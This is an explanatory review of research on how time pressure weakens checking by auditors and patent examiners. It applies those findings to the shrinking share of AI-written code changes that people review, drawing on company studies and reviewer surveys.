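Some researchers have found that time pressure improves judgement. Perry describes a 1997 experiment by Glover, who asked auditors to assess the risk of misstatement in a client's accounts receivable, the money its customers owe. Irrelevant information usually makes such assessments more moderate than they should be, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The effect was weaker among auditors under greater time pressure, apparently because they concentrated on the relevant facts.

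Choo reported something similar in 1995, according to Margheim and colleagues. Auditors' judgement improved as pressure rose from low to moderate, because they ignored irrelevant information. When pressure rose further, they began to ignore relevant information too, and their judgement got worse.

This fits the Yerkes-Dodson law, a 1908 idea from psychology that performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls. The law may well be right, but unless researchers can say in advance how much stress it takes for performance to start falling, they can fit almost any result to some part of the curve.

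Glover's and Braun's results may differ because of what the auditors had to find. Narrower attention helps when the answer lies in the main material and everything else is a distraction. In Braun's experiment, the signs of fraud lay outside the main task, so narrower attention made auditors worse at spotting them. Reviewers of AI output have to follow the main logic of a change and also notice anything odd that nobody told them to look for.

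Other experiments found no clear effect. In Perry's online questionnaire of 149 auditors and other accounting professionals, workload had no consistent effect on their risk assessments. The averages leaned towards heavier workloads making the assessments worse, and Perry suggests that the sample may have been too small or the wrong mix of people. An online questionnaire also can't closely recreate months of long hours.

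In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, 67 accounting students played junior auditors who found information that might or might not matter. Most reported it whether or not a deadline was close, and whatever their senior seemed to prefer. But they were students, not auditors, and they seem to have reported it partly to avoid responsibility for the decision. A junior auditor can do that by passing a doubt to a senior, but a reviewer who gives the last approval before a merge has nobody to pass it to.

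A more general objection is that most of these experiments give people no warning of the time pressure. Mocadlo notes that Solomon and Brown raised this objection in 1992, because auditors usually know when they will be busy and can plan for it. Low and Tan later found that auditors did better under time pressure when they were warned of it early. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm time pressure does in real firms.

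### Real audits with earlier deadlines

Researchers who study real audits cannot watch the checking, so they use signs that it went badly. Each sign has its own weakness.

| Measure | What researchers take it to show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual accruals (income or costs booked before the cash moves, beyond what one would expect of a similar company) | Managers stretched the accounting rules and the auditor let them | Honest companies can have unusual accruals, and false accounts can look normal |
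| Corrected misstatements | The auditor missed an error that the company later had to fix | Errors that nobody ever found |
| Days until the audit report | How much strain the audit firm was under | Whether the days went on checking or on waiting |
| Mistakes in the audit report | The audit team reviewed its own work carelessly | Whether the team checked the accounts properly |

The first two measures also don't separate the auditor's work from the client's. If a company's accounts contain more errors, its auditors may have caught fewer or its bookkeepers may have made more.

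From 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made many larger listed companies file their annual reports sooner, which shortened the time available for their audits. *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that those companies' reported profits became less reliable, but only where the rule reduced the number of days between the end of the company's financial year and the date of the audit report. Reliability did not fall at companies whose auditors already finished early enough to meet the new deadline. The harm was greater among the smaller of the affected companies, and greater after the first change of deadline than after the second.

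This is better evidence than a comparison of rushed and unhurried audits. The SEC changed the deadline, so the shortage of time wasn't confined to badly run audits. If something else had damaged all the companies' accounts that year, the accounts of companies that lost no audit days should have got worse too.

Lambert and colleagues interpret the result as a decline in audit quality, but the companies also had to prepare their accounts faster, so some of it may have been hurried bookkeeping. Their survey of 32 retired audit partners supports both readings. The partners said time pressure made it hard to get complex valuations from clients, evaluate them, and settle disputes over corrections. Evaluating a valuation is the sort of subjective task that suffered in Mocadlo's experiment.

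Dong, Tate and Xu (2020), in *Unexpected Consequences*, studied smaller companies that the earlier deadlines did not cover. Their audits took longer to finish if their auditor had many clients with the earlier deadlines, and companies in that position were also more likely to change auditors. Those that moved to an auditor with fewer such clients then got their audits back sooner.

These clients had the same time as before to prepare their accounts, so a shortage of auditors is a good explanation for the delays. But the delays don't show that the audits got worse, because the auditors may have kept their standards and taken longer to finish. In *Distracted auditors, audit effort, and earnings quality*, Afzali, Afzali and Ittonen (2024) studied audit offices that were distracted by clients in financial trouble. They link this distraction to less effort on the offices' healthy clients and less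 reliable profit figures in those clients' accounts, so the effects of pressure are not always limited to delays.

### Audits in the busy season

Most companies end their financial year in December, so auditors have to check their accounts in the months that follow. Heo, Kwon and Tan (2021), in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, could study this rush in unusual detail because South Korea began requiring audit firms to publish their fieldwork dates and the hours worked by each rank of staff. They counted a firm as busy on any day when more than 20% of its clients were in fieldwork, and an audit as a busy-season audit if at least 70% of its fieldwork fell on those days. Of the 1,016 audits they examined for the 2014 financial year, 671 were busy-season audits and 345 were not.

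Companies later corrected misstatements in 14.8% of the accounts audited in the busy season, compared with 10.1% of other accounts. The busy-season accounts also had larger unusual accruals. The two groups of clients were similar in size, debt and profitability, though the busy-season group used the four largest audit firms somewhat more often.

Fieldwork averaged 7.1 days in the busy season, compared with 8.3 at other times. The researchers estimate that auditors with more than three years' experience worked 12.4 hours a day during busy-season fieldwork. These senior auditors still spent fewer hours on each busy-season audit (about 305, compared with 329), though the difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for client size. Junior auditors' hours hardly changed.

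The main reason for caution is that the difference in misstatements disappeared when the researchers counted only material errors, those big enough to matter to investors. There were only 91 of these, so the study could have missed a real difference. Auditors may also have let small errors pass while still catching serious ones, as the reviewers in Agoglia and colleagues' experiment might have done. Heo and colleagues add that managers have a motive to describe serious errors as minor, so some of the errors classed as immaterial may have been serious.

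More hours from the people who did the audit fieldwork were associated with a smaller rise in unusual accruals, but not with fewer misstatements. More hours from the partners who reviewed the work were not associated with a smaller rise in unusual accruals. Review partners told the researchers that they spend longer on audits with complicated problems, so long reviews may partly reflect those problems. Reviewers also can't easily make up for evidence that nobody collected.

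Being busy does not always lead to poor work. Heo and colleagues cite Goodwin and Wu, who argued in 2016 that audit partners choose how many clients to take on and should stop before their work suffers. On this view, a partner with many clients may be someone who can handle them. The argument is much weaker for people who cannot choose their workload, such as a programmer whose colleague has an AI agent open nine pull requests in an afternoon.

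Auditors believe that long hours lower the quality of their work. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues surveyed 776 current and former auditors, mostly below the rank of manager, for *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (2018). The auditors reported working about 65 hours in an average busy-season week and about 80 at the peak, and on average they thought quality began to suffer beyond 60. Of those who described how workload affects quality, 87% described harm, and a few thought it improved the work. One remembered that late in the season, managers and partners "would sign off on just about anything" as a job was finishing.

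These findings are all perceptions. Nobody measured whether the auditors missed more errors after the sixtieth hour, and the former auditors may have left because they hated the hours. Persellin and colleagues cite the experiment by Agoglia and colleagues as a reason to think that heavy workloads may not always lower quality. Still, the auditors put their ordinary busy week above the level they considered safe.

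### Mistakes in the audit report

Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, looked for wrong dates, missing required wording and spelling mistakes in the audit reports for 1,875 company-years. Reports signed close to the filing deadline had more mistakes. Several people on the audit team review a report before it goes out, and the researchers treated a surviving mistake as a sign of poor review. The report is one of the few documents that the audit team is wholly responsible for, so the client's bookkeepers can't be blamed for its errors.

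The published version, *Audit process ineffectiveness* (2024), also found that mistakes were less common in riskier audits, which again suggests that people take more care when they know the stakes are high. Companies whose audit reports contained mistakes were more likely to correct their accounts later. But a typing error doesn't prove that anyone neglected the accounts, and difficult audits may both finish late and exhaust the team, so that people blame the deadline for problems that started much earlier.

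### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

The US patent office provides a good test from outside accounting, because researchers can follow the same reviewers as their time shrinks. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, and spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion typically cuts their time per application by 10 to 15%, until the most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior.

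Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they then scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. In their data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at one senior grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior grade, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

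The 29% figure alone would not prove much, because senior examiners differ from junior ones in many ways. They may be better at recognizing a good application, or the stricter examiners may have quit. Following the same examiner over time avoids the problem of who stays. It also helps separate the effect of less time from that of more experience, because experience builds up gradually while the allotted time drops on the day of the promotion. Promotion could still change other things at the same time, such as how closely the examiner is supervised.

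The extra patents that hurried examiners granted seem to have included more mistakes, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research. Frakes and Wasserman saw signs of this both in later challenges in the United States and in foreign patent offices' decisions on the same inventions. The applications that hurried examiners rejected, however, were no more likely to end in an appeal.

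The errors went in one direction because, as Frakes and Wasserman explain, the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner has to find a reason to reject it, and one who runs out of time before finding a reason grants the patent. Code review has a similar bias, because a reviewer has to explain a request for changes but can approve without writing anything. If the comparison holds, reviewers who are short of time will mostly err by approving bad code and will seldom block good code.

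### How strong is the case for cause?

The experiments and the patent study are the strongest evidence that time pressure itself makes checking worse. In the experiments, the researchers controlled the time limit, but the tasks were short and the stakes were low. The patent examiners were making real decisions over many years, and they became more lenient as their time shrank. It would be quite a coincidence if both results had some other explanation. The audit-market studies would not be enough on their own, because rushed auditors often have rushed clients, but they make it harder to argue that professionals who can see the pressure coming plan around it.

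Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much time pressure worsens checking. The effect depends on how short time is and on whether people can do parts of the task superficially without being caught. People sometimes still check an item carefully when they know it is risky, and the audit evidence that time pressure harms checking is weaker for serious errors than for small ones.

The patent study is probably the best guide to the effects of a large shortage of time. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, each reviewer ended up with about twice as many changes to review. The most senior patent examiners face about the same increase in time pressure compared with the most junior, but they have years of practice to help them adjust.

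## Why can an organization lose careful review without noticing?

An organization can count how many items its reviewers finish every week, but it seldom learns which errors they missed. When reviewers hurry, it sees the time saved at once, while the damage may take years to appear, if it ever does. This can happen even when everyone reports their work honestly. In audit firms, some people also falsify their timesheets, which makes the shortage of time even harder to see.

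### What it takes to control a process

In 1980 Otley and Berry set out four conditions for saying that a process is under control, which Willmer (1983) lists. The process needs an objective, and someone must be able to measure the results against it. Someone must also have a model that predicts what the process will do, and the person in charge needs alternative actions to choose from.

A thermostat meets all four. It has a target temperature, a thermometer, a switch, and a reliable rule that the room gets warmer when the heating is on. Audit firms can control their costs in roughly the same way, by comparing recorded hours with the time budget. A partner also knows about how much the firm will save by taking a senior off the job.

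Pierce and Sweeney argue that an audit fails the second condition, and so is not "in control" by these standards, because its quality is so hard to measure. They cite Pentland, who called the audit "a kind of uncontrolled experiment" because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

The third condition is doubtful too. A manager who cuts ten hours of review from a budget can predict the saving quite accurately, but can only guess how many more errors will get through. After the cut, the manager can see that spending has fallen, but not whether more errors are getting through.

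Managers could ask the people who did the work how well they did it. *Auditors’ self-assessment of engagement quality and the role of stakeholder priority* tested how reliable such answers are, using a survey at one of the four largest audit firms in Sweden. The main analysis covered 251 auditors in 101 teams. They rated the overall quality of a particular audit and reported how much the team had used eight shortcuts, including premature sign-off.

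Auditors who reported more shortcuts rated the work lower, so the ratings were somewhat informative. Both answers came from the same questionnaire, though, so people's wish to sound consistent may explain some of the link. But auditors who put their employer or the client first rated the work more highly than their reported shortcuts would suggest. When the researchers separated the auditors by rank, they found this only among partners, who are responsible for the final opinion.

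### Two tasks and one reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why measuring one part of a job can harm the rest. Earlier economic models of how strongly an employer should reward work mostly assumed that the worker had one task, but Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker with several. In one of their examples, a factory pays by the piece. If the employer can easily count the pieces but not judge their quality, workers may make more pieces of lower quality.

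In the simplest version, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. An extra minute of work is equally tiring on either task, but the employer pays a bonus only for measured results. A worker who cares only about pay therefore moves all the effort to the measured task.

The employer can't solve this by paying for the second task, because nobody can measure it. If both tasks are essential, the best policy in the model is to drop the bonus and pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a contractor working on someone's home. The customer can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. A bonus for finishing on time makes the customer worse off, even if the contractor doesn't mind taking risks.

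The proof assumes that people like working, up to a point. A contractor on a fixed wage therefore still does a reasonable amount of work and, having no reason to prefer either task, divides the time as the customer wishes. Without that assumption, nobody on a fixed wage would do any work.

Few programmers earn a bonus for each approval, so the model fits code review only loosely. They are more likely to get rewards such as a manager's praise for a short queue or thanks from a colleague who was waiting. Professional pride also gives them a reason to read carefully, so they would probably shift only some of their attention from reading to approving.

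The model also allows for the opposite result, in which rewarding the measured task can help both tasks because doing the measured one makes the unmeasured one easier. A programmer who reads colleagues' changes carefully learns the codebase and may write better code, so an organization that rewards only written code might still get some careful reading.

When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This is the popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Her students' scores then no longer showed what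 they had learned.

When reviewers read each change before approving it, the number of approvals is a fair guide to how much they read. If managers then press for a shorter queue, reviewers can approve more changes without reading more. With AI-written code, the number could become a poor guide even if nobody sets a target. Where every change needs an approval before merging, approvals rise whenever the agents produce more changes, so the number mainly measures the agents' output.

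### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A reviewer has 600 minutes a week and divides them equally among the items that arrive. One item in ten contains a single error. The chance of finding the error after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/15), so the reviewer finds 63% of errors in 15 minutes and 86% in 30. Under this formula, the reviewer has about a 6.5% chance each minute of spotting an error they haven't yet found.

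With n items a week, each gets 600/n minutes, and the expected number of escaped errors is 0.1 × n × e^(−40/n).

| Items per week | Minutes per item | Items with an error | Errors found | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 15 | 4 | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 8 | 3.15 | 4.85 |

Doubling the number of items from 20 to 40 multiplies escaped errors by 5.4, and doubling it again to 80 multiplies them by another 3.3. A manager watching the dashboard would see only that approvals had doubled each time. The first doubling is close to the increase in items per reviewer at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

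Counting the errors that reviewers find would not help much, because that number also rises, from 1.73 a week to 3.15, so the reviewer seems to be doing better. The number found per hundred items falls from 8.6 to 3.9, which should be a warning, but a manager could easily take it as proof that the AI was making fewer mistakes.

If the error rate and the reviewer's total time stay the same, doubling the items doubles the errors and halves the time for each item. If shorter reviews also miss a larger share of errors, escaped errors will always more than double. The factor of 5.4, however, depends on the chosen figures. If errors were so hard to find that it took an hour to catch 63% of them, the first doubling would multiply escaped errors by only 2.6, because the reviewer would already have been missing most of them.

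The results also depend on dividing time equally among the items. If all the errors in a 40-item week were in 20 items that the reviewer could recognize in advance, spending the whole 600 minutes on those would reduce the number of errors let through from 1.47 to 0.54. Doubling the reviewer's hours would have the same effect. However, the formula assumes that review starts catching errors from the first minute. If the reviewer needed five minutes to work out what each change was for, 6.8 errors would get through in the 80-item week.

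The AI may also get better as it gets faster. If its error rate halved every time its output doubled, it would still produce two faulty items a week, but escaped errors would rise from 0.27 to 0.74 and then to 1.21 because the reviewer would have less time for each item. To keep escaped errors at 0.27, the error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% at 40 items and about 0.6% at 80.

Improvements of that size are quite possible and would make shorter reviews harmless. An organization might also decide that 40 changes a week are worth 1.47 escaped errors. But it can't make that choice sensibly if it only knows the number of approvals.

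### How hidden hours keep the budget small

Auditors who leave hours off their timesheets also remove the evidence that the budget was too small. In an invented example, an audit has a budget of 100 hours and takes 115. The auditor does 13 of those hours at home and leaves them off the timesheet, which shows 102. Whoever plans next year's audit sees a job that nearly met its budget and allots about 100 hours again. The next team is then about 15 hours short too, and last year's records make the budget look sufficient.

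Ikuta (2017) describes this cycle in *Reducing Underreporting by Aggregating Budgeted Time*, drawing on earlier research. Partners often use the recorded hours to set next year's fee and staffing too, so the firm may promise the client a price based on hours that nobody could meet. Unreported hours can also mislead a regulator. Eight of the 28 audit quality indicators that the PCAOB proposed in 2015 relied to some extent on recorded hours.

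More detailed time records may not help. In Ikuta's first experiment, participants learned that they had gone over budget on a job with eight tasks, and some also learned that their hours would affect their promotion prospects. Those with promotion at stake hid more time when they had to report each task separately than when they reported a single total.

The cycle depends on firms basing their budgets on past records, and there is good evidence that they do. *Investigating the influence of auditor characteristics on audit budget ratcheting* used figures from South Korea, where listed companies must disclose the planned and actual hours of their audits. Between 2018 and 2022, budgets tended to rise after an audit had run over. Hong, Hwang and Roland also found that budgets followed past results in a large set of Korean data. This is partly good news, because it suggests firms allow more time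 when they can see that the work needed it. An auditor who hides an overrun may therefore deprive the next team of extra hours.

Bedard, Ettredge and Johnstone (2008), in *Fee pressure and the longitudinal dynamics of audit engagement budgeting and reporting*, suggest that managers sometimes hesitate to add hours to an audit's budget after an overrun because they worry about long-term profits. The audit team may record fewer hours the next year because a second overrun would look bad in their evaluations.

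The same three researchers also examined 89 yearly audits from 2001 to 2003 at two offices of one international firm. According to the Korean working paper, they found that budgets fell more after an audit came in under budget than they rose after one ran over. If that were common, false timesheets would shrink budgets faster than honest ones could restore them. But neither Korean study found this imbalance in budgeted hours, and both had much more data, so the imbalance may have been peculiar to that firm.

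In the Korean disclosures, recorded hours tended to fall after an overrun. The teams may have become more efficient or hidden more of their time. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually long audit is often followed by a more ordinary one. The records can't separate these explanations. Hong and colleagues found that larger budgets were associated with better audit quality, as measured by unusual accruals, but found no such link for increases in actual hours. This may be because recorded hours don't accurately reflect the work done, or because difficult audits take longer.

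Auditors can lose their jobs for under-reporting their hours, as Bernardi and Arnold note, yet the practice has lasted, partly because managers reward it. Agoglia, Hatfield and Lambert (2015), in *Audit team time reporting*, asked managers and partners to evaluate a senior who seemed to have worked more hours than the budget allowed. The senior had reported the hours accurately in some versions and hidden some of them in others. Managers were more likely to ask for the under-reporter on a future job. When the client was desirable, their evaluations also tended to encourage under-reporting. Partners showed no sign of encouraging it.

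If real firms work like this, partners may want staff to report their hours accurately but depend on managers who prefer those who underreport. The partners would then not know how short of time their teams were.

In *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms*, Sweeney and Pierce identified six ways of altering time records, each with its own motives and results. They concluded that firms avoid the conflict between cost and quality by sending staff mixed messages about time, and that parts of this habit have become routine. According to Pierce and Sweeney, McNair made a similar argument in 1991. The ambiguity is useful because a firm's official rules protect its reputation while its informal habits keep it in business. On this view, some firms fail to notice the problem because they would rather not know.

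Code reviewers don't usually fill in timesheets for each review, so they have none to falsify. But if a team kept its queue short by reading code in the evenings, the effect would be similar. The team would appear to have enough reviewers, and its manager would have a weak case for hiring more.

### Why the bad news comes late

Most careless approvals cause no trouble, because most items are sound, so reviewers might not learn to slow down. In the worked example, cutting a review from 30 minutes to 15 lets through one extra error in about 43 items. The other 42 times, the reviewer saves 15 minutes and no extra error gets through. The reviewer could naturally conclude that the shorter review was good enough.

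A company may not notice when its auditors do poor work. Sweeney and Pierce, in *Audit Quality Threatening Behaviours*, interviewed 18 finance staff at seven listed companies in Ireland. All were qualified accountants who dealt with auditors regularly, and half had been auditors themselves. Most thought it would be very difficult to catch an auditor taking a shortcut, because they didn't see the work programme or know how much testing the auditors did. One was sure that "there are documents I have given the auditors that they haven't really read" but could not show which ones.

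A former auditor said that colleagues without audit experience might go a week without seeing an auditor and think, "I must be doing a great job". A programmer whose change is approved without comment could make the same mistake.

Most interviewees did not expect shortcuts to have serious consequences. They pointed out that auditors test only small samples anyway, and that a well-run company has its own controls against error. They may be right about most shortcuts at most companies. But one interviewee said that where controls are weak, the trouble can come back "if not this year, then in ten years' time". By then, the junior who skipped the test may well have left the firm. Another interviewee observed that auditors have the strongest incentive to take shortcuts with risky clients, where shortcuts also do the most harm.

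The finance staff generally would not report a shortcut even if they saw one, though some would complain about a weak auditor. A shorter audit meant less work for them, and one joked that they would be delighted. An engineer who has asked an AI agent for a change is in much the same position, because the engineer hopes for a quick approval.

Some of the feedback in an audit comes quickly. Several interviewees said they thought they had settled a question with a junior auditor, but someone came back a week or two later because a manager wanted more evidence. One believed that the next level of review caught the "vast bulk" of the weak explanations. These were the impressions of 18 people, but they suggest that a second reader can catch a poor check long before it does any damage. A pull request that needs only one approval has no second reader. Automated tests give programmers feedback within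 minutes, but only on the problems the tests cover.

Even an organization that tracks its escaped errors could take a long time to see a change. Suppose the team in the worked example hears about only one in five of the errors that get through. After the reviewer's load doubles from 20 items to 40, the team would learn of about 1.2 errors every four weeks, up from 0.2. If errors came to light at random, roughly three in ten four-week periods would still pass with no known errors. And if each error took six months to surface, a team that doubled its output in January would still be seeing the results of last year's slower reviews in June.

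## What has happened to human review of AI-written code?

At one software company that researchers followed for more than two years, the share of code changes with no human review rose from about a tenth to nearly a third. By the end, people commented on only about a fifth of changes. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, but that is a weak test of whether more errors got through. Reviewers elsewhere mostly report more work and more pressure to hurry, though some say they check AI-written code more carefully than their colleagues' code.

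### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a company that makes customer-support software for other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers its code records and tool logs but took no part in the analysis, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

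The number of pull requests opened per active developer roughly doubled in ten months. The average was 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

The researchers found little sign that people were splitting their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance, and developers were active on only about one more day a month. So the reviewers had more and longer changes to read.

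AI probably did not cause all of the increase, though reviewers had to handle all of it. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

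### More approvals, about as many comments

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (at least one human-written comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
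| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer gave about three reviews with comments a month throughout the study, but by the end was giving roughly twice as many silent approvals as at the start. Measured by comments, the typical reviewer did as much careful work as before, but that work covered a smaller share of the changes.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the year. If the shares in the table apply to those two periods, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65. But the number without a human comment rose from about 61 to about 245, and the number that no person reviewed at all rose from about 11 to about 99.

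The fall in comments may exaggerate the fall in diligence, because human reviewers have less to write when an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems. That explanation works less well for the fall in human review of any kind, because the unreviewed changes did not even get an approval without comments.

### How the queue got shorter

In the researchers' data, the time it took for 90% of merged pull requests to go from first commit to merge rose during 2025 to a peak of nearly 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

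For changes that got a substantive review, the same measure peaked at nearly 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. Meanwhile, the company sent a smaller share of its changes through substantive review, and late in the study it began to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval. A manager could easily have misread the overall fall as a sign that reviewers had caught up.

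The company chose to let changes through without human review, so nobody had to hide anything, whereas an auditor who signs off a skipped test deceives the audit firm. Even so, the company had chosen to measure its goal by merged pull requests, and that count did not reveal the lack of review.

### Did more errors get through?

The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the share that reversed earlier work fell slightly, so reversals grew a little more slowly than pull requests. If each pull request had contained as many errors as before and hurried reviewers had missed a larger share of them, escaped errors should have grown faster than pull requests. For a given developer, AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 1.4 times as many reversals and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

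Because a bad change may soon need fixing, the researchers also checked whether the same developer opened a bug fix in the same code repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others. But developers also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often after AI-labelled changes, so they seem simply to have been busier. The difference between the two figures could easily have arisen by chance, and the result after 14 days was similar.

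The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they say that they cannot rule out other costs. The measures have several gaps:

- The count of reversals shows how many pull requests undid something. It does not show whether a person had reviewed the change they undid.
- The count of quick repairs leaves out repairs by colleagues, and the researchers did not know which files each fix touched.
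- Neither measure captures service failures, or code that works today but will be hard to change next year.
- The study ended in April 2026, just as output reached its peak, so many of the most lightly reviewed changes had only had weeks to go wrong.

The biggest gap is that these comparisons are between AI-labelled changes and other changes. Measuring how much human review helped would require comparing changes that people reviewed with similar changes that they did not review.

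On a favourable reading, AI reviewers caught what people no longer had time to catch, or AI-written code contained fewer mistakes to begin with. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that reviews by AI agents have already made human review no longer worthwhile. The company's steady reversal rate fits that argument, but it would also fit a slow build-up of faults that nobody has noticed yet.

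### AI-written changes drew slightly more comments

Reviewers at the company do not seem to have been less strict with AI-written code than with other code. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After the goal was announced, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than those without it and were about as likely to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, though they went through no more rounds of revision.

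The 9% figure is consistent with the overall decline because it compares two kinds of change that the same overloaded reviewers handled in the same month, while the decline happened over time, as the total grew. The company also applied the AI label itself, and labelled changes may have been harder to understand for reasons other than size.

Larger collections of reviews also suggest that AI-written code gets a different kind of attention. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, it found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They also asked less about what the code was for, with attempts to understand the change making up 17% of their comments on agent-written code and 31% on human-written code. Agents may answer more of these questions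 in advance in their long descriptions, or reviewers may see little point in asking about the reasons for a choice no person made.

### Meta and the open-source projects

Meta has had a similar increase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the lines of code in each human-merged change rose 105.9%. If the two figures cover much the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. These figures show that reviewers fell behind, but not whether they also read less carefully.

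Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which can approve and merge a change without a person if several automatic checks rate it low-risk. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Staff reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused failures in live services a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that are likely to be safe, such as the removal of unused code, and those would have caused less trouble whoever reviewed them, so the figures don't show that it reviews better than people do. Some human-written changes never qualify, including any to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting.

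In open-source projects, human review of agent-written code may instead have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) includes an analysis of public GitHub projects. More than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Projects that at first merged agents' work without review seem to have begun treating it more like human work.

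Much of that review was not independent, however. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who reviewed the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and that either choice was defensible. The trend they reported also conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that reviewers' approvals rose and their comments fell over time.

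Figures that combine several AI agents can also mislead when the mix of agents changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports review records for 51.2% of pull requests by GitHub's Copilot but only 5.4% of those by OpenAI's Codex. If developers moved from one agent to the other, the combined review rate could change a great deal even if every project reviewed code exactly as before.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects had more code but fewer human review comments per line. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Comments per line can exaggerate the decline in review, because AI systems tend to write longer code. Reviewers have no reason to comment more just because a change is wordy, though someone still has to read the extra lines.

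### What reviewers say about their own reviews

Records of comments and approvals cannot show whether reviewers wanted to read more carefully than they did. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at an unnamed large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen because they reviewed an unusually large amount of code. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code and got 2,590 usable responses. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

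Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-written code became common were asked to compare the periods before and after. The remaining respondents in each row of this table saw no change.

| Compared with before AI-written code | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Authors who could not explain their change | 49% | 26% |
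| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. On separate questions, 56% agreed that review drained them more than before, and 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for it.

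The interviewees described several sources of pressure. One said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that leaders saw how fast AI could produce code and did not plan time to review it. Some thought that counts of merged pull requests mattered more in performance reviews, and one mentioned having to merge three a week. Rewarding merge counts is much like paying factory workers by the piece, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

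One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would also have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team realized this only after the change had gone into the codebase. Interviewees said that such changes often pass their tests, and that a reviewer needs to know the product well to see the harm.

Shallower reading could be a sensible priority or a shortcut, as it could when auditors concentrate on risky areas. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI tools had already dealt with the small mistakes, but for others it was the only way to get through the queue.

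These results rest on people's memories and opinions. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and people who were annoyed about review may have been more likely to respond. Most of the comparison questions went to only part of the sample, so the figures for thoroughness and pressure each come from roughly 240 to 320 of the 2,590 people in it. But people tend to play down their own lapses, as the auditors seem to have done, so the share who review less thoroughly than they would like may be higher than the survey suggests.

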